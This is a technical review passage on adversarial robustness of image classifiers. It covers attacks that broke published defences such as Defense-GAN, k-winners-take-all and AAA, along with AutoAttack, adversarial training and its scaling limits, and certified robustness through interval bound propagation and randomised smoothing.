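### Defense-GAN and reparameterisation

Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network trained to turn a list of random numbers z into a realistic handwritten digit. To classify an image x, the defence searches for the z that makes G(z) as close as possible to x, then classifies G(z) instead. The generator is meant to reproduce the digit but not the attacker's changes.

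The search is a long run of gradient descent. To get the gradient for x, an attacker has to work back through every step, as if through an extremely deep network, which makes the gradient unusable. When the inventors tried this with the Carlini and Wagner attack, it fooled the strongest version of their defence less than 5% of the time. They had put no limit on the size of the change, so the low success rate was a clear sign that the attack was flawed.

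Reparameterisation removes the search from the calculation. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the defence's clean-up step g leaves its outputs alone: g(h(z)) = h(z). For Defense-GAN, h is the generator itself. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Find the z whose digit G(z) is closest to the original image.
2. Adjust z by gradient descent to minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)), which has the same form as the Carlini and Wagner objective.
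3. Submit G(z) as the adversarial example.

The gradient now passes through the generator only once. This attack found an adversarial example for every image, at 1.46 times the average distance needed against an undefended classifier.

The attack would defeat Defense-GAN if the defence's search were perfect. It failed in practice because the search often moves the attacker's digit to a slightly different image that the classifier labels correctly. Athalye and colleagues resorted to BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time, so they count Defense-GAN as only partly broken.

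The perfect-version result is still one of the more informative in the study, because Defense-GAN and PixelDefend both rest on the hypothesis that an attack moves an image away from the set of natural-looking images, so that moving it back would undo the attack. Yet every adversarial example in this experiment was a digit that the generator itself could produce. The evidence is limited to MNIST, and a generator only approximates the real set of handwritten digits, but it suggests that a network can have adversarial examples among natural-looking images too.

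### Thirteen defences tested by their inventors

Tramèr and colleagues reported that the share of new defences tested by their inventors with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and circumvented every one using existing techniques. The inventors of twelve of the defences checked and confirmed the results.

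ME-Net is a good example because the paper tested its defence thoroughly and used BPDA. The defence deletes a large share of an image's pixels at random and fills the gaps by matrix estimation, which infers missing entries from the overall pattern of the rest. The classifier trains on these reconstructions. The paper's BPDA attack treated the whole procedure as the identity function on the backward pass, which is a reasonable use of BPDA. The paper dealt with the randomness by restarting the attack several times, but each step still relied on a single random set of deleted pixels, so its direction was mostly noise. The paper also tried two attacks designed for ME-Net, and both did worse than the standard one.

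Tramèr and colleagues added expectation over transformation (EOT) to the attack, averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 35% to 15% for ME-Net with standard training and from 50% to 32% for ME-Net with adversarial training. The same network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust, much as thermometer encoding had.

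Tramèr and colleagues then attacked ME-Net's classifier directly, without the deletion and reconstruction steps, and could not get its robust accuracy below 10%. An ordinarily trained network usually drops to about zero. Training on reconstructed images had apparently given ME-Net's classifier slightly more robust features, as its inventors had suspected. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether a stronger attack would eliminate the remaining robustness.

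The k-winners-take-all defence deliberately masks its gradients. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. The inventors assumed that if gradients were useless, the strongest remaining threat was a transfer attack from a separately trained copy. But two copies of a network can differ greatly internally, and transfer attacks are often weak. Tramèr and colleagues instead smoothed out these abrupt changes by estimating an average gradient from 20,000 random points around the image. Robust accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary model and from 50% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

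A third defence, asymmetrical adversarial training, had no masked gradients, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive. In one version, an ordinary classifier labels the image, and a separate detector for that label then accepts or rejects it. The inventors' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for wrong classes. If the classifier has mistaken a cat for a dog, only the dog detector's score matters, but this attack may raise the deer detector's score instead. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class at a time, pushed the classifier towards it, and then raised only the matching detector's score. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images.

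Some of the other failures had more ordinary causes. The original evaluation of one group of networks, trained to disagree with each other, used only ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut robust accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. A different kind of attack eliminated the rest.

For a few defences, Tramèr and colleagues measured how far adversarial examples were from the original inputs, which is better evidence about the networks than a fall in accuracy. One defence compresses images to protect against attacks that change only a few pixels. Fooling it took a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model. Another detects tampered speech recordings by checking whether the transcript of the first part matches the start of the full transcript. Evading it raised the median change needed from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536. In both cases,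 adversarial examples remained at nearly the same distance, and the defence had only made them harder to find with the attacks its inventors used.

The study by Tramèr and colleagues shows that surviving an inventor's own adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence is robust, even when the inventor is competent and has followed the published advice. Reusing old attacks is not enough either, because, as a rule of thumb they suggest, someone can build a defence that stops any given attack without being robust. The study does not explain why networks have adversarial examples, nor does it show that no defence can work. The thirteen defences were not a random sample of those published, and Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the ideas behind them may have merit in another form.

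### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein approached the same problem from the other side. They blamed faulty evaluations on the need to tune an attack afresh for every defence, so AutoAttack runs its four attacks with fixed settings:

1. Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. This version of PGD sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, checks its progress at intervals, and halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss or if progress has stalled. It then restarts from the best point so far.
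2. Auto-PGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, with a limit of 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

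The DLR loss deals with the kind of masking that defensive distillation had caused. In its basic form it is

DLR = −(z_y − z_r) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_r is that of its strongest rival, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the top three logits are 9, 7 and 4 and the first is correct, the loss is −(9 − 7)/(9 − 4) = −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.4, so a network cannot flatten this loss just by producing enormous logits.

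Using several attacks proved worthwhile because each sometimes fails badly. On a model from one of the thirteen defences, which replaces the usual training loss, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 89.48%, while the DLR version reduced it to 0%. On a k-winners-take-all model, FAB did not lower the clean accuracy of 79.28% at all, but Square Attack cut it to 20.44%. Across the deterministic models, the DLR attack was the most reliable, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best of the four attacks.

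Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. An attack tailored to a particular defence can be stronger. AutoAttack's four attacks together left the k-winners-take-all model with 18.5% accuracy, while the tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Both groups tested four of the same defences, and on two of them AutoAttack only partly succeeded while the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many detectors.

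Because defences can be designed to beat a fixed test, Croce and colleagues say their public ranking supplements AutoAttack with adaptive attacks. The ranking accepts stronger attack results from outsiders, and the software warns users when its result may be unreliable. The ranking also excludes models with zero gradients, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimisation while classifying. These exclusions correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. AutoAttack's agreement with other attacks at the top of the ranking is therefore reassuring only for models without these features.

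*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack would rarely succeed in practice because its changes at 8/255 are so easy to detect. But AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors, and detectors that catch such attacks have often failed against attackers who do. The criticism is a reason not to treat AutoAttack as a model of a real attacker, but it does not mean that its robust accuracy figures are too low. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, mentions the criticism but still reports AutoAttack results.

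### Misleading scores: the AAA defence

A defence can also mislead an attacker who never uses gradients. Square Attack needs only a model's output scores. It makes random changes to an image and keeps those that shrink the margin, which is the correct class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) proposed a defence, AAA, that alters the scores after the network has classified the image, so that the margin appears to move the wrong way.

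The simpler version, AAA-linear, divides margins into intervals of length 6 and reverses the order within each. An attacker who cuts the true margin from 5 to 4 sees it rise from 1 to 2, and so discards a useful change. The label stays the same, and ordinary users see only slightly altered scores. On CIFAR-10, a model with AAA kept 80.59% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 67.44% for the best adversarially trained model. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness, because it is meant only for attackers who see nothing but scores.

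An attacker who suspects AAA-linear can keep the changes that seem to weaken the attack. Chen and colleagues therefore offered a second version, AAA-sine, in which the displayed margin alternately rises and falls as the true margin shrinks. They expected it to confuse adaptive attackers as well.

In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) describe an attack that gets past the AAA defences. The attack first keeps changes that lower the displayed margin. After a set number of consecutive failures, it switches to keeping changes that raise the margin, and when it stalls again, it switches back. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 0.05, about three times the usual one, and 2,500 queries per picture. For one network, RegNet-Y, accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5% with AAA-sine and from 79.9% to 17.5% with AAA-linear.

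AAA-sine still offered some protection, since the ordinary Square Attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to only 3.1%. It slows the attacker's search but does not change the network itself. The same is true of the replacement proposed by Fu and colleagues, which makes the displayed margin jump unpredictably between two values. It kept at least 66.3% accuracy on RegNet-Y against four search strategies, all of which they chose themselves. They note that it does not affect attacks that use only the labels. Such attacks usually take thousands of queries, while score-based ones may need dozens, but the defence leaves the adversarial examples they look for unchanged.

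## Adversarial training, the empirical defence that has lasted

Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine conference defences in 2018, and the two that held up both used adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. The method changes only the training data, so it adds no component whose gradients could fail.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

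min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images x with labels y. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training. If the weights brought this quantity close to zero, no attack within the budget could succeed, whatever method the attacker used. PGD comes in only because nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network.

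For a linear score, the maximum is easy to compute. The worst change lowers the correct class's lead by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training on the worst case penalises each unit of weight by ε. Giving weight to a colour value then helps only if that value is shifted towards the correct class by more than ε on average, because the attacker can shift it back by ε.

Adversarial training needs the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the maximum loss over perturbations δ. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions this gradient can be computed by finding the worst δ, holding it fixed and taking the ordinary gradient there. Deep networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because common components are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues used the gradient anyway, and the loss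 on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

### One training step

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, each training step went as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and their labels.
2. Move every colour value by a random amount of up to 8.
3. Run seven steps of PGD against the current weights, with a step size of 2.
4. Compute the loss on the resulting images, with their original labels, and update the weights to lower it.

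When training reuses an image, the attack starts from a new random point and targets a network whose weights have changed since the image was last used.

The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. The iterative attack beat the single-step one, and white-box attacks beat black-box ones, so the results show none of the usual signs of gradient masking. Adversarial examples made on a separately trained robust copy reduced the network's accuracy to 64.2%. Examples made on an ordinarily trained copy reduced it only to 86.0%, close to its clean accuracy, so the robust network had lost most of the weaknesses that ordinary networks share.

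Later attacks have lowered the model's original robust accuracy by less than two percentage points, and RobustBench now lists it at 44.04%. The listed clean accuracy, 87.14%, differs from the original, so the weights may not be exactly those first tested.

Mądry and colleagues also found that the method needs large networks. When they trained very small ones against PGD, the networks put every image in the same class, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Their explanation is that an ordinary classifier only has to draw a boundary between the training images, while a robust one has to keep the boundary out of a box around each image, which requires a more complicated boundary.

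### When single-step training collapses

Most of the computation in a training step goes into the attack, so replacing its seven steps with a single step of FGSM would save much of it. This works at a small enough budget, because the loss is close to linear over such short distances and FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD. But when Mądry and colleagues trained a network with FGSM at a budget of 8, it had no robustness to PGD.

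*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 2/255 kept 74.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. Those trained at 12/255 classified 80.23% of clean images correctly but 0.00% of attacked ones. Starting FGSM from a random point didn't prevent this collapse, and it cut clean accuracy to 61.65%.

Researchers call this abrupt failure catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a network with FGSM at 8/255, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, a single pass through the training images. FGSM attacks kept failing, so nothing in the training loop looked wrong. Pan then repeated the run and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy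 rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction, which is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. FGSM had stopped finding adversarial examples, so the network was in effect training on ordinary images from then on.

The min-max objective explains how this can happen. With a weak attack in place of the true maximum, training can lower the measured loss equally well by moving adversarial examples out of range or by distorting the loss surface so that the attack misses them. Pan checked this by moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level the whole way, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77%, so the training loss did almost nothing to push the weights back. Weak tests can also miss this unintended gradient masking. A three-step PGD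 attack put the collapsing network's robust accuracy at 86%.

The running average of the weights kept a robust accuracy of 44–46% through the collapse. Pan resets the weights to this average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than a set amount. Pan applied the resets to a single-step method whose loss also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, while none did with them, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack then averaged 50.45%. But the resets failed on plain FGSM training, the setting in which Pan had measured the collapse, because there the drift eventually shifts the average too. The account of why training cannot recover is convincing, but it is less clear why the weights start to drift in that direction.

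### From 44% to 74%

Training against multi-step attacks has improved steadily. The CIFAR-10 entries below come from RobustBench and use a perturbation budget of about 8/255 and no photographs beyond the standard training set. All the networks are WideResNets. The first number in each network's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width as a multiple of the standard width.

| Year | Network | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
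|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 70-16 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2019 entry introduced a loss, TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against agreement between the network's outputs on clean and attacked versions. The largest later gains came with synthetic images, which a generative model produces to resemble the dataset. From 2020 to 2023, robust accuracy rose by 13.5 points on the same architecture. The quality of the synthetic images seems to matter as well as their number. The 2023 entry used half as many as its predecessor, from a better generator, and did much better, though its training recipe differed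 in other ways too. Network size has a separate effect. One 2021 project trained three networks with the same 100 million synthetic images, and robust accuracy rose from 58.50% for the smallest to 63.38% for the next and 66.10% for the largest.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) holds the 2024 record. MeanSparse, another 2024 defence, appeared to beat it with 75.28%. MeanSparse takes a network that has already had adversarial training and adds an operator that suppresses small departures of a feature from its average value. Flattening small differences also tends to flatten gradients, which is a familiar problem. When evaluators attacked the model with Auto-PGD and BPDA, its robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the original network without the operator. The same happened with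 a second CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% without the operator. It also happened on CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes, where RobustBench lists 44.78% under AutoAttack, 42.25% under the adaptive attack and 42.66% for the network without the operator.

Extra attacks have done much less damage to models that rely on adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack lowered the leading model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. For the leading CIFAR-10 model, RobustBench lists no attack that lowers robust accuracy below AutoAttack's figure. By contrast, a defence that added a differential-equation block to an adversarially trained network fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators attacked the original network and transferred the examples.

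No model on the list has passed 73.71% since. *VanillaBench* noted in 2026 that the newest model there dates to 2024, so the lack of progress may partly reflect a shortage of new entries.

### What robustness costs

Bartoldson and colleagues counted the computation in one training step of their own method, which uses ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes through the network, one to compute the outputs and two for the gradient. Their adversarial step takes as much as 27 forward passes, about nine times the computation of an ordinary step. The attack accounts for 21 of these, and the weight update, which uses both clean and attacked images, accounts for six.

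Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary images, and *VanillaBench* measures this gap for all 186 models on RobustBench. The table shows average gaps in percentage points.

| Setting | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
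| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces performance, since the best ordinary models also have better designs and sometimes far more data. It covers only 90 of the robust models, because for most of the others *VanillaBench* had no published figure for the same architecture and used the figure for a related one instead.

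The averages include many old models, and on CIFAR-10 the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has shrunk. The leading robust model reaches 93.68%, only about a point below the 94.78% of the ordinary WideResNet that RobustBench uses for comparison. But the robust model is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra images, and the best ordinary model reaches 99.50%. Some theorists argue that part of the gap is unavoidable.

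A third drawback is that the protection is narrow. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. On CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions, such as random noise, RobustBench lists an accuracy of 82.82% for a large network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 92.23% on clean images. A much smaller network trained with random noise instead scored 85.04%, though it had an advantage because noise is one of the corruptions in the test.

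Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested how far robustness generalises by fine-tuning three ImageNet networks with coloured geometric masks laid over half of the images. The networks became robust to masks with a different structure, but not to masks in new colours. Six volunteers sorted masked photographs into ten classes with over 93% accuracy at every opacity tested, while most of the networks given the same task became much less accurate even with the faintest mask. The fine-tuning did not search for the worst mask at each step, as adversarial training does, so it was a weaker method, and training with a full search might have generalised better.

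### A predicted plateau near 90%

Larger networks and more data had both helped, so Bartoldson and colleagues tested how much further increases in both would help. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven versions of a generator, whose quality the researchers measured by FID, a score that is lower when generated images more closely resemble real ones. The scores ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. The project took 238 training runs.

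They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. With perfect synthetic data it is

L(N, D) = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to estimate. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is what remains when both are infinite. Poorer data multiplies E by a power of (1 + FID), and B by another, so bad images raise the floor as well as slowing the descent. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the basic constants from 40 runs with the best generator and the effects of quality from three others. The formula then predicted the losses for two generators they had left out.

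It also implied that model size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record-holder was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the old record-holder, which had 267 million weights. The 73.71% model followed the same rule with a larger budget.

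The long-range forecast is that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. That is also about the study's estimate of human performance. Getting to about that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record model. On 25,000 of the graphics processors that were current in 2024, it would take about 3,000 years.

That is an extrapolation across almost nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The 90% is also indirect, because the formula predicts a loss that mixes clean and attacked images, and the researchers converted that loss to accuracy with a second fitted curve. A variant of the formula gave a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48. A safer, nearer-term conclusion is that each further point of robustness takes many times more computation with current methods.

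### Attacked images that people misread

An error floor above zero could mean that the method is limited, or that some test images have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, marking each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then classified the original images.

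The people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images they were shown, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. The model classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly. If the people would have done the same, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, which is the basis for the estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label.

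A stricter count gives a smaller number of invalid images, 727, or 7.3% of the test set. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had in effect drawn an object of another class. The rest did not clearly show anything.

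The study is small, and its participants were not independent. They must also have misread more than a tenth of the original images, which are only 32 pixels wide, so the attack did not cause every invalid image. On the other hand, AutoAttack is designed to find changes that fool the network, and changes chosen to fool people might have made more images invalid.

A 2023 study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, which Bartoldson and colleagues cite, supports the main finding. They found that small ℓ2 changes to high-resolution ImageNet photographs can mislead people, and do so more easily when the attacker makes them against a robust network. In an earlier experiment, adversarial examples made on ordinary networks fooled people only when they had very little time to look. Adversarial training therefore seems to change what an attacker has to do. A faint pattern that means nothing to a person is enough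 to fool an ordinary network, but to fool a robust one the attacker often has to change what the picture appears to show. None of the broken defences in the earlier rounds produced comparable evidence of a change in the network itself.

### A limit of the method or of the benchmark

Removing the invalid images leaves the gap between the best model and people at about 17 points. On the 9,273 images that remain, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. Of the 2,629 images the model got wrong, 1,902 were still recognisable, so invalid images don't explain most of its current errors.

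The figure of about 79% that Tramèr cited for the smaller budget of 4/255 is also far from perfect, even though an attacker there has much less room to change what a picture shows.

The benchmark's limits matter more at high scores. A model that matched people would score only about 90%, and a model that scored 100% would have to give the original label to pictures that now look like something else. The human score agrees with the predicted plateau, but the match could be luck because each figure is uncertain by several points.

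The two limits may also be connected. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used during training also produce invalid images, so the network learns to call a picture a horse when it no longer looks like one. They recommend attacks that produce only valid images. This would require a better test than ε for whether a change has altered what a picture shows. Training against such attacks might move the plateau, but their scaling formula cannot predict by how much, because it is based only on training runs that used the existing attacks.

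## Certified robustness and randomised smoothing

Every robust accuracy in the earlier rounds is an upper limit, because a better attack could still lower it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a failed attack that was misleading. PGD, run for 200 steps from ten random starts with a budget of 0.1, could not make a small network misclassify a handwritten 8. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same budget that made the network classify it as a 2. If the exhaustive search had also found nothing, it would have proved that no attack within that budget could fool the network on that image.

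A certificate is a proof of this kind for one model and one image, but it does not prove that the model's answer is right. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate at a given radius (the size of change that the certificate covers).

Exact proofs require a lot of computation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 neurons. Faster methods either prove that an image is safe or give no result, and they sometimes give no result for a safe image.

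### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in a network with a range that is certain to contain it. Take a toy network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and an attacker who can move each of them by up to 0.1. Two neurons compute

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂,

and the correct class leads its rival by h₁ − h₂ − 0.1, which is 0.3 for the original input. The ranges pass through the network one layer at a time:

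1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. h₁ therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and h₂ between 0.2 and 0.6. Both are positive, so ReLU, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves them unchanged.
3. The lead therefore lies between 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.1 and 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7.

A negative lead would mean a wrong answer, so the method does not certify the input. But the attacker cannot produce a negative lead, because h₁ falls to 0.6 only when x₁ is 0.5, and h₂ rises to 0.6 only when x₁ is 0.7. The lead does not depend on x₁, which cancels out, leaving 2x₂ − 0.1, and this never falls below 0.1. The network withstands any change smaller than 0.15, but interval bounds can certify only changes smaller than 0.075.

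For a layer with weight matrix W, the radius r of each range becomes |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs. Dropping the signs at every layer loses the cancellations, and the errors multiply. If twenty layers without ReLU each took the sum and difference of two numbers, as the toy neurons do, the final ranges would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times too wide. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved that the bounds of an untrained linear network loosen exponentially with depth. ReLU adds another problem when a range includes zero, because the neuron may then be on or off and the bounds have to allow for both (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026).

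Because the bounds are loose on ordinary networks, Gowal and colleagues trained networks to suit them. Their loss uses the worst scores that the ranges allow, and they raised the budget slowly from zero during training. Computing the bounds takes about as much work as two forward passes. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they raised the best certified accuracy for a single network from 21.78% to 32.04%. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, they reached 6.13% with a budget of 1/255, where guessing would give 0.1%.

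Training with these loose bounds works better than training with tighter ones, apparently because tighter bounds make the optimisation harder, but it lowers clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues showed that the bounds of a two-layer linear network are exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output change that output in the same direction. The toy network doesn't meet this condition, because x₁ raises the lead through one neuron and lowers it through the other. Networks that do meet it can represent far fewer functions.

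Newer methods soften the rule by combining interval bounds with adversarial training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) tuned several of these methods across the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, and found that recent advances were much smaller than claimed, especially at larger budgets. The 32% from 2018 is therefore probably still a fair guide to what interval training can certify at 8/255.

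### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues used a method that makes no assumptions about the network. They start with any base classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often when random noise is added to the picture:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise η is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve, and σ is its standard deviation for each colour value. Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The theorem is that g's answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

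R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

Suppose that there are two classes, that f labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat", and that nothing else about f is known. An attacker who moves the picture by δ moves every noisy copy by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all classifiers with this 99% share, the one that loses the most "cat" votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. To give 99% of the votes to "cat", this boundary must be 2.33σ from the original picture. After the move, the share of "cat" votes is Φ(2.33 − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half until ‖δ‖ reaches 2.33σ. Because this is the worst case, f also keeps its "cat"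 majority up to that distance. The result is tight because the classifier with the flat boundary would fail just beyond that distance, so the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the picture and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how often that label appears.
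3. From the count, calculate a lower limit on pA that holds with at least 99.9% confidence.
4. If this limit is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), which assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival. Otherwise abstain.

A count of 99,100 out of 100,000, for example, gives a lower limit of about 0.99. Unlucky noise can produce a false certificate, with a chance of at most 0.1% per picture, or at most about ten false certificates on average over 10,000 test pictures. Sampling also caps the radius at about 3.8σ, because the lower limit on pA is 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

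Certifying a picture took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the picture. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures. An attacker can make it abstain more often by altering pictures so that the top two classes nearly tie. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports an analytic version that certifies pictures almost ten times faster.

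### Why the guarantee shrinks in ℓ∞

The theorem limits the total length of a change (ℓ2), but the usual ImageNet budget limits the change to each colour value (ℓ∞). Changing all d values by t gives a change of length t√d, so a radius of R in ℓ2 guarantees only R/√d in ℓ∞. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, whose square root is about 388. The radius of 1.16 therefore covers a change of about 0.003 per value, or 0.76/255. Image files store colours in steps of 1/255, so this is less than one step, while the usual budget is four.

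More noise would give a larger radius, but guaranteeing 4/255 with pA still at 0.99 would require a σ of about 2.6, which is 2.6 times the full range of a colour value. The highest σ Cohen and colleagues used in their ImageNet tests was 1, and clean accuracy had already fallen to 44% at that level.

Two groups showed in 2020 that changing the type of noise does not solve the problem. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that if the noise for each value is drawn independently from the same distribution, the largest ℓ∞ radius it can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d for fixed σ and vote shares. For a classifier that adds up all the values, an increase of roughly σ/√d per value is enough to change the vote because, as with the linear score, deliberate changes add up while noise mostly cancels.

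Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that no noise distribution can guarantee a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier unless the noise variance grows in proportion to the input dimension d for at least 99% of the input values. Dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius is therefore close to the best that smoothing can do.

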